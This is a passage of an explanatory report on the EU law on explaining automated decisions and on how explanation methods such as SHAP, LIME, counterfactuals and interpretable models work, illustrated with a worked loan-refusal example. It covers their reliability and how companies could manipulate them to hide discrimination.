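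### What consumer groups and companies want

BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations, wants official guidelines on Article 86. It argues that the Court's reasoning in CK's case should apply to Article 86, because both laws require something "meaningful" and both explanations are supposed to help people exercise their rights. BEUC also says companies should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and a company that thinks it owes no explanation should have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. That would be an improvement, since Article 86 sets no deadline.

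BEUC also wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act and complain about them to a market surveillance authority. Consumers should be able to find out, for example, that the system lacked effective human supervision, had biased data or had not been properly validated. This is probably more than an individual explanation can achieve. The loan applicant's letter might show that her postcode counted against her, but evidence of bias would have to come from thousands of other people's results. The bank would also have to report its own breaches to a customer who might sue it. If guidelines are not enough, BEUC wants the EU to consider changing the law.

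The Austrian cases show the companies' objections most clearly. Dun & Bradstreet argued that a scoring formula is a trade secret, and the agency in the Supreme Administrative Court case objected to explaining decisions that nobody could identify. The second objection has some merit, because an agency can't explain how a shop used a score if there is no evidence that the shop used it. The Court's judgment weakened the first objection. An agency can describe how different data would have changed one person's result without publishing its formula, and can show the formula to the authority in confidence.

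Refusing to explain has also become riskier. ADVANT Beiten's *Datenschutz Ticker Oktober 2025* (2025) reports a €492,000 fine for a company that automatically rejected credit card applications, some from people with good credit, and did not properly inform applicants as required.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR provisions may change before Article 86 is of much use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend them in a wider package, also called the Digital Omnibus. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, says the package was pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029. The Commission's version would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Banks could then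 automate loan refusals with less legal risk, though applicants would keep their right to an explanation.

According to Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), the Commission's proposal would also let a company reject an access request as abusive if the person is pursuing aims unrelated to data protection, such as driving up severance pay after a dismissal. People often want an explanation because they are in a dispute about something else, such as a loan or a job, though employers understandably object to requests that serve mainly as a bargaining tool. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the package would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

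None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. Negotiations with Parliament come next. Austria's Datenschutzbehörde predicted in *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that Parliament and the member states would need at least two to three years from December 2025 to agree.

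## How do explanation methods work on a real decision?

Whatever the law ends up requiring, a lender with a complicated scoring model needs a method for explaining its decisions. The available methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, even when nobody has made a mistake. This is easiest to see with a score simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 600 points and sets the pass mark at 550. Arrears (missed payments) lower the score by 60 points, and a short history at the current address lowers it by 20. Having both takes off a further 40, perhaps because past borrowers with both problems defaulted unusually often. An applicant with both scores 480, so the lender refuses her.

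| Arrears | Short address history | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 600 | Pass |
| No | Yes | 580 | Pass |
| Yes | No | 540 | Refusal |
| Yes | Yes | 480 | Refusal |

Neither problem alone accounts for the extra 40 points, so anyone measuring the arrears' effect on her score has to decide how many of those points to include.

### Sharing out the lost points

*Feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the result. The best-known method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP.

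The calculation needs someone to compare the applicant with. Take a person who has neither problem and scores 600, and change that person's inputs into the applicant's one at a time. If the arrears come first, the score falls by 60 to 540, and the short history then takes off another 60. If the short history comes first, it costs only 20, and the arrears then cost 100. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders:

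- arrears: (−60 − 100) / 2 = **−80**
- short address history: (−60 − 20) / 2 = **−40**

The two values add up to the 120 points between 600 and 480. For n inputs, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison person's, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always ½, so the formula gives the averages above.

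The explanation changes if we compare the applicant with someone who has no arrears but also has a short address history. This person scores 580. Only the arrears differ, so they account for the whole gap, **−100** points, and the short history accounts for **0**. The model, her data and the refusal are unchanged, but a letter based on the earlier comparison would attribute a third of the lost points to her address history, while a letter based on this one would not mention it.

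Both letters would be correct, because they use different comparisons. The choice of comparison also matters in real models. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) concludes that it changes attributions "not just in quantity, but also in quality". According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), Google advises using a single comparison case only if it is an informative reference. For someone refused a loan, an obvious reference is the person who only just passes. In this example that person has 580 points, so the explanation would leave out the short history.

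SHAP usually compares the applicant with many people and averages the results. If half of those people had neither problem and half had only a short address history, their average score would be 590, and the applicant's SHAP values would be −90 and −20.

These numbers can differ from what she would gain by fixing each problem. With the 600-point comparison, the arrears have a value of −80, yet removing them would raise her score by 100. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that SHAP values match the effect of changing an input exactly only in *additive* models, where each input's effect doesn't depend on the others. Without the extra 40 points, the lender's rule would be additive, and the arrears would have a value of −60 in either comparison. In the paper's heart disease model, the SHAP values for age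 rose with age among similar patients, although making one patient older in the data lowered the predicted risk.

### A simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and uses the model to score each one. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. This formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, serves as the explanation.

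The example allows only four versions of the file. Suppose LIME halves a version's weight for each change from the applicant's own data. The best-fitting formula then starts at about 618 and subtracts 87 for arrears and 47 for a short history. It gives her 484 points instead of 480, because a plain sum cannot reproduce the extra 40-point penalty. If each change instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the formula subtracts 96 and 56, which are close to the 100 and 60 points she would gain by fixing only that problem. The figures in the letter therefore depend on how quickly the person running LIME chooses to make the weights fall.

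Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly irregular even close to the case. But the software can measure how well its formula fits and report the result to the user. A lender could print that figure next to the reasons.

LIME can also help the company that builds the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation highlighted words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

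### SHAP with many inputs

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because the number of possible sets of inputs doubles with every additional input. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) uses a lending dataset from the US credit-scoring company FICO. The paper's version has 43 inputs, which makes about 8.8 trillion sets for a single applicant.

One shortcut is to draw some of the possible orders at random and average each input's contribution over those. Another is Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted sum much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the sets of inputs are weighted in one particular way, a fit over all the sets produces exactly the Shapley values, so a fit over a sample of sets estimates those values. The weights are largest for sets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs. With ten inputs, for example, a set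 of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a set of five.

A scoring model usually can't handle an application with blanks, so SHAP replaces the inputs it leaves out with values from other people's files. Because the common version treats the inputs as independent, it may run the model on impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years, and use those scores in a real applicant's explanation.

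### What would have changed the result

A *counterfactual explanation* states what the result would have been if a fact about the applicant were different, rather than dividing up the points. Without the arrears, she would have scored 580 and passed. With a longer address history, she would have scored 540 and still failed. Both statements are true whichever comparison person the lender prefers, and she could not have learned from the −80 and −40 alone that a longer address history would not have been enough.

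Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people such statements with every automated decision, favourable or not. Software searches for an altered applicant x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the altered applicant's score f(x′) is from the required score y′. The second part measures the distance between the real applicant x and the altered one. The software raises λ, the weight on reaching the required score, until it finds a change that brings f(x′) close enough to y′.

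The explanation depends heavily on how the software measures distance, since there is no natural way to compare €200 more income with one fewer credit card. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs. They tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With unscaled distances, one student's explanation was that an earlier grade average of −1.6 would have led to an average prediction. With the recommended scaling, the explanation kept earlier grades the same and changed the exam score.

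For the black students, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which is good evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

A real application might pass with a higher income, a smaller loan, fewer credit cards, or a combination of smaller changes. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because the mathematically closest one may not be the most useful. For example, an applicant who can't increase their income may be able to ask for a smaller loan.

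Some counterfactuals are impossible to act on. The applicant cannot go back and make the payments she missed two years ago, so "without the arrears" leaves her little to do except wait for the record to expire. But if the arrears belong to someone else with the same name, she can see from the same explanation exactly what to contest.

Cheon and colleagues measured how many refused applicants had no feasible way to get approved, not counting impossible changes such as becoming younger. On the FICO data, 22.2% had no way under logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability, and 53.1% had none under XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On another dataset, the share was lower under XGBoost (11.5%) than under logistic regression (15.6%), so more complicated models aren't always worse for applicants.

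They also tested the common practice in US lending of sending applicants the inputs with the highest attribution scores. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP's four-reason lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no input that, if changed alone, could have reversed the refusal. This is partly unavoidable, because only 41% of the refused applicants could have been approved by changing a single input. Still, applicants who read such a list as advice will often waste their effort. Cheon and colleagues would instead rank inputs by the proportion of feasible changes that lead to approval.

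Even a feasible counterfactual may stop being true before the applicant can act on it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and learns that $14,000 would have got her the loan. She saves for two years and applies again at 34, but the model may treat 34-year-olds differently. A larger improvement can also fail where a smaller one would have succeeded. One applicant in the study by Cheon and colleagues was using 99% of her available credit, and the model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%.

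Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" that states the limits of an explanation. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises a rejected loan applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks and warns that this will work only if she doesn't open a checking account. Without the warning, she might open one and not know why the lender refused her again.

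### Models that need no separate explanation

The four-row table at the start is itself an interpretable model. It shows the applicant how much each problem counts against her, what would have got her the loan, and that the lender penalises the combination. Neither SHAP nor LIME adds anything she could not work out from the table.

Larger interpretable models include scorecards, short lists of if-then rules, and additive models, which use a separate curve to score each input and then add up the scores. *Explainable boosting machines* are additive models that a computer fits to the data, and they can also include some combinations of inputs, such as arrears with a short address history. But a model in one of these forms isn't always understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a weighted sum in which hundreds of inputs matter.

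In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for using interpretable models wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which.

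Interpretable models also make it easier for people to catch errors and add what they know. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It takes more than 130 inputs. If 1% of them are entered incorrectly, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With the lender's table, a loan officer who discovers that the arrears were a bank error can correct the score to 580 herself.

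Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. The list performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it might be interpretable if published. Companies have little reason to replace such products, since they could not charge for each use of three published rules. Rudin therefore floats a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

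The claim that "explanations must be wrong" applies only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A counterfactual such as "Without the arrears you would have scored 580" doesn't imitate the model, and the lender can check it by running the model once more. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one for a particular person, and the model can't take account of facts outside the database. This is a good reason not to rely on a single counterfactual, but it doesn't make the counterfactual false.

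### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as income and debts. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a special prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as black boxes on those data.

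Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models predict a dataset about equally well, a simple one is probably among them. This seems likely to apply to loan repayment, which depends on many things banks have no record of, such as a future illness or divorce. But the argument only gives a reason to look for a simple model and doesn't show that one exists.

Other evidence from credit scoring is less favourable to Rudin's claim. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many smaller models, gained 3 to 5 points on how often a model ranks a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. A lender whose model improved from 78% to 82% would avoid some bad loans and might approve some good applicants it now refuses. Interpretable methods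 have improved since 2015, though, so the gap may now be smaller.

Recent studies mostly suggest that how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model depends on the data and the model chosen. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using a score with a maximum of 1. On one dataset, XGBoost barely beat logistic regression, by 0.716 to 0.701. On another it won by 0.942 to 0.476, but a decision tree, which is also interpretable, reached 0.844. The paper's own interpretable neural network beat the best black box or came within about 0.02 of it on six datasets, and fell 0.064 short on the seventh. Similarly, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) finds that explainable boosting machines are competitive with XGBoost and random forests on standard datasets, including one on credit card fraud.

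*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It compares these methods only with one another, so the results don't show how much performance a lender would lose by giving up a black box. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which would be, so a lender can't choose a method from a ranking. A company that has tried only logistic regression therefore has too little evidence to conclude that interpretable methods perform too poorly.

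Lenders can also combine the two approaches. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) argues that adding SHAP to a black box doesn't automatically satisfy the guidelines for banks' risk models. It proposes using SHAP to find the most important inputs and then building a small interpretable model from those. The lender uses SHAP only during development, and the reasons given to the applicant come from the small model.

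For credit scores, the evidence supports Rudin's milder proposal better than the claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Under that proposal, lenders would have to report how well interpretable models did on their own data, which would show how much accuracy each lender gains by using a score its officers can't follow. Annex IV of the AI Act doesn't expressly require this comparison.

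### Images and text

The usual objection to interpretable models such as scorecards is that they work only on tabular data. A scorecard can award points for three years in the same job, but a single pixel in a photograph has no meaning on its own. The objection matters under the AI Act because Annex III also covers tasks such as sorting job applications, which often consist of free text.

Rudin answers with a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to identify the bird, so the comparisons it displays are part of the calculation. Its accuracy was close to that of the ordinary networks that Rudin's colleagues adapted.

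Other image models first estimate named concepts, such as "yellow beak", and then use them to make a prediction. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that other information can still affect the prediction, which makes the model accurate but its explanation unfaithful. It proposes having one model describe the image in words and a separate one classify it from the description alone. A person can read the description, but it comes from a large model whose workings are opaque.

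For text, the strongest counterexample is a language model from the company Guide Labs, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model has about 8 billion parameters and is built around a library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts. Its last step adds up the contributions of these concepts and an unlabelled remainder, so the company can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. The model's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In the paper's experiments, the loss in performance from interpretability didn't grow with scale.

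This weakens the objection considerably, although the model is small by 2026 standards. It is also interpretable in a narrower sense than a scorecard, because the final addition is exact but a large neural network still computes how strongly each concept is present. A job applicant could learn that the concept "career break" counted against her, but she could not follow how the network detected a career break in her CV.

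### Matching the methods to the law

Article 86 requires an explanation to cover the "main elements of the decision", and the Court of Justice's ruling requires it to cover the "procedure and principles actually applied". UNESCO's recommendation calls for a "meaningful explanation". None of the three specifies a method, but some methods fit each phrase better than others.

| Method | What the lender could write to the applicant | Closest legal phrase | What is missing |
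|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Compared with someone who has neither problem, arrears cost you 80 points and your short address history 40. | "Main elements of the decision" | What would have got her the loan |
| LIME | For applicants like you, arrears lower the score by about 87 points and a short address history by about 47. | "Main elements of the decision", approximately | The exact penalties, including the one for having both |
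| Counterfactual | Without the arrears, you would have scored 580 and passed. | "Meaningful explanation" | How the lender calculates the score |
| Interpretable model | Here is our points table, with your row marked. | "Procedure and principles actually applied" | Why the lender chose those penalties |

Only the points table shows the whole procedure, but it would have to be short to meet the Court's standard of a concise explanation. The Court also said that counterfactuals may be enough, so even a lender with a black-box model can probably rely on them.

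*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) rates methods on scales from 1 to 5 and likewise finds that none is best overall. Under Article 86, SHAP is among the best for faithfulness, while decision trees are among the best for simplicity. Such ratings can't show whether a particular letter is adequate. For instance, a SHAP letter that leaves out the comparison person would give the applicant two numbers with no clear meaning.

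*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) objects that the usual approaches to explainability are too technical and neglect how people justify their conclusions in law and science. The points table shows the applicant that a short address history lowers her score by 20 points, but not why it should count against her. To justify the penalty, the lender would need evidence, such as repayment records showing that people who have recently moved default more often.

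## How far can these explanations be trusted?

A lender may have sound evidence for every factor that its model counts against applicants and still send an applicant reasons that misdescribe what the model did. The applicant could spot the mistake herself if the model were a short points table. Testing an explanation of a neural network requires experiments on the model, and the result depends on which experiments the tester chooses.

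### Testing for faithfulness

Three common tests all change the applicant's data and record what happens to the score:

- *Infidelity.* The tester uses the explanation to predict how the score will move when certain inputs change, then measures how far off the predictions are.
- *Sufficiency.* The tester keeps only the inputs that the explanation names. The model should still give nearly the same result.
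- *Comprehensiveness.* The tester removes the inputs that the explanation names. The result should now change a lot.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Suppose a lender holds two records of an applicant's missed payments, one in its own files and one from a credit register. Either record alone lowers her score by 60 points, and both together also lower it by 60. High debts lower it by another 40. If her letter has room for only one reason, the sufficiency test ranks the register entry higher, because on its own it would lower her score by 60 points, compared with 40 for the debts. The comprehensiveness test ranks the debts higher, because removing them would raise her score by 40 points, while removing the register entry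 would not change it.

The result of the infidelity test also depends on which changes the tester tries. The earlier applicant, who had arrears and a short address history, scored 480. SHAP attributed 80 lost points to the arrears and 40 to the address history, but fixing only the arrears would gain her 100 points, and fixing only the address history would gain her 60. The table tests both pairs of numbers as explanations.

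| Change to her file | Actual gain | Predicted from 80 and 40 | Predicted from 100 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the arrears | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Remove the short history | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Remove both | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| **Average squared error, all three changes** | | **267** | **533** |
| **Average squared error, one problem at a time** | | **400** | **0** |

SHAP does better if the tester includes the change that removes both problems, and much worse if the tester fixes one problem at a time. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, so whoever picks a test has to justify it by what the explanation is for. They apply this to the US, where a lender that refuses credit must give notice of its "principal reasons". A US bank has proposed choosing the reasons by their average contribution under a version of SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues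 find that the purpose and rules of these notices support some of the choices in that procedure but leave others open. In the EU, the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", but neither its judgment nor the AI Act specifies a test.

Sanity checks can at least rule out bad explanation methods. A method that gives much the same explanation whatever the model does isn't describing the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that gradient saliency, which highlights the inputs to which a neural network is most sensitive, fails such checks. SHAP can come close to failing too. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations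 of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart. Bordt and colleagues conclude that sanity checks can exclude unreasonable methods but can't settle which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often have to choose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 routinely used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

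Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. One neural network used seven characteristics of defendants scored by COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these characteristics were negatively correlated for several defendants, so characteristics near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs. It was stronger still for a network that sorts news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words.

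Some disagreement between the methods is harmless because they measure different things. Nearly all the interviewees accepted that LIME's numbers and SHAP's are not directly comparable. They objected when the methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, the order of their importance or the direction of their effect. Those are also the differences that would matter to an applicant, because they would change the reasons given in her letter.

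In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When the explanations differed, they chose the SHAP explanation two-thirds of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third, they said one explanation better matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The study's much-quoted figure that 86% use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people, though it is consistent with the other answers.

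Researchers have since reduced part of the problem. LIME can give different answers each time it runs because it draws its altered files at random. SHAP has a fast, exact algorithm for models built from many decision trees, which are common in credit scoring, so its explanations of those models don't vary randomly. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a score for how stable explanations are. With LIME on German Credit, a random forest scored 0.79 and LightGBM, another tree-based model, scored 0.64, so a lender could consider stability when choosing a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree more. This would make letters more consistent, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

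### What attributions can't reveal

A loan applicant who reads that her income lowered her score by 40 points will probably assume that earning a little more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values can't in general support this conclusion.

A model that uses only income shows why. Suppose the applicant scores 500 and the comparison group averages 540. SHAP values must add up to the difference, so her income gets −40 regardless of how the model would score her at other incomes. If she earned €1,000 more, one model might give her 510 points and another 490. Both models produce the same explanation, but she would need opposite advice to improve her score.

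The theorem treats the reader as someone who must decide between two possibilities, for example that a higher income raises the score or that it lowers it. *Sensitivity* is the reader's success rate when one possibility is true, and *specificity* is the success rate when the other is true. Someone who flips a coin gets 50% on both, and someone who always gives the same answer gets 100% on one and 0% on the other. Guessing therefore always adds up to 100%. For a reader who relies only on the attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case:

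specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

With any explanation method that is both *complete* and *linear*, the reader has no guarantee of doing better than a guess. A method is complete if the values it gives the inputs add up to the gap between the person's result and the comparison average. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate score for each input, each input's value depends only on its own part of the sum. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

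The theorem also assumes that the comparison data includes people who differ noticeably from the applicant, which is nearly always true, and that the type of model is flexible enough to respond to its inputs differently for people similar to her than for people unlike her. Neural networks usually are, but a plain weighted sum isn't, and SHAP gives the right answer for that kind of model.

To check whether the worst-case result matters for real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained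 sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The networks were small, and credit models are often built from decision trees, so the figures don't carry over directly to a bank's models.

The theorem leaves open the obvious alternative of changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to test whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output never changes faster than the inputs do. With one input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs. With ten inputs that can change together, it takes about 20,000 runs to get a chance above 90%. A bank can run its model that many times, but the applicant has no access to it.

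Correlated inputs also limit how far explanations can be trusted. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. If two inputs carry much the same information, one well-trained model may rely mostly on the first and an equally good one mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. If a bank refits its model every year, an applicant refused twice on the same file could get different reasons each time.

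In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions on diabetes data, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. For a typical applicant in the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

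Grouping related inputs helps. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution to single inputs can fail when inputs are correlated, even for very simple functions, but that attribution to groups can succeed. In the duplicate-record example, the lender could treat both entries as one item, "missed payments". Missed payments then take off 60 points and debts take off 40, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests give consistent results. The lender still has to decide which inputs belong together, which is easy for two copies of one record but much harder for income, occupation and postcode. *The Attribution Impossibility* also provides a template for disclosing instability, which would at least warn the reader.

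### Hiding discrimination

The explanations discussed so far were honest attempts to describe the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) looked at what a dishonest company could do. They built models that decided only by race or gender but whose explanations pointed to something harmless.

The trick exploits the artificial files that LIME and SHAP create to probe a model. Many of these describe unlikely people, so a second model can learn to recognise them. The system discriminates when it processes a real person's file, but switches to a decoy factor, such as loan payments as a share of income, when it detects an artificial one. The explanation method therefore analyses mostly decisions based on the decoy and reports it as the reason.

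| Dataset | What the model really used | LIME ranked the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranked the real reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | Race | 100% of cases | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (US communities) | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

A dishonest company could fool LIME without changing any of its discriminatory model's decisions about real people. The models disguised against SHAP agreed with the original on only 91% of real cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. The company would also have to know which method people will use, since a model disguised against LIME didn't fool SHAP. And it would have to write the deception into its software, where a code review might find it.

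*Fairwashing* means creating the false impression that a model is fair. It needs no change to the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches through short lists of if-then rules for one that imitates a black box closely but looks fairer. It minimises this sum:

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The error is the share of cases where the rules and the black box disagree. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ makes the list shorter.

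On US census data, the black box predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found a rule list that agreed with it on 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A company could show complainants this list as a summary of its model, making the model look fairer than it is. The summary was less convincing on reoffending data, where the best list halved the gap between racial groups but agreed with the black box only 74.8% of the time.

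The program handled individual complaints more easily. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, it could find rules that gave her the same result and showed no gap between men and women with similar files. Matching the black box's result for one woman is a weak requirement, but she has no other result to check the rules against.

Progress against manipulation has been modest. In their follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that fairwashed explanations also worked for people outside the original group and for other black boxes, so they will be hard to detect. They propose measuring the risk by calculating how fair or unfair an explanation could look while still imitating the model closely. *SHLIME* (2025) addresses the attack by Slack and colleagues, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of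 credit risk models, still lists vulnerability to that attack as a weakness of both LIME and SHAP.

### Choosing a flattering explanation

A company can get an explanation it likes without cheating. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants to find out how the model works, from adversarial ones. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has an interest in giving reasons that are hard to challenge.

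The bank also picks the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and each choice can change the reasons. In the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. An outsider would struggle to object to any one choice, because each is defensible on its own. SHAP's mathematical guarantees don't stop the bank's choices from changing the reasons, since they apply whichever comparison data it picks.

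*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she belonged to that group, but it tells her instead that she would have got it with twice her income. Both statements may be true, so rerunning the model would confirm the explanation she received, and she would never learn about the discrimination.

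Bordt and colleagues conclude that in such settings post-hoc explanations of single decisions are "either trivial or harmful". They argue that anyone allowed to query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but less helpful to the applicant, who can't query the model and may only want to know whether the bank counted a loan she has repaid.

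The law could also limit the bank's freedom. A regulator could require lenders to fix the method, settings and comparison group before anyone complains, and to use them for every customer. A lender could still choose a procedure that made it look good overall, but it could no longer pick a convenient reason for each customer. The US bank proposed roughly this kind of procedure, and Shanklin and colleagues could criticise it because the bank had spelled it out.

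### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the loan officer decide whether to trust a score. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. This complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models, which relies partly on people spotting errors in them, because a points table helps the officer find a mistake only if the officer looks for one.

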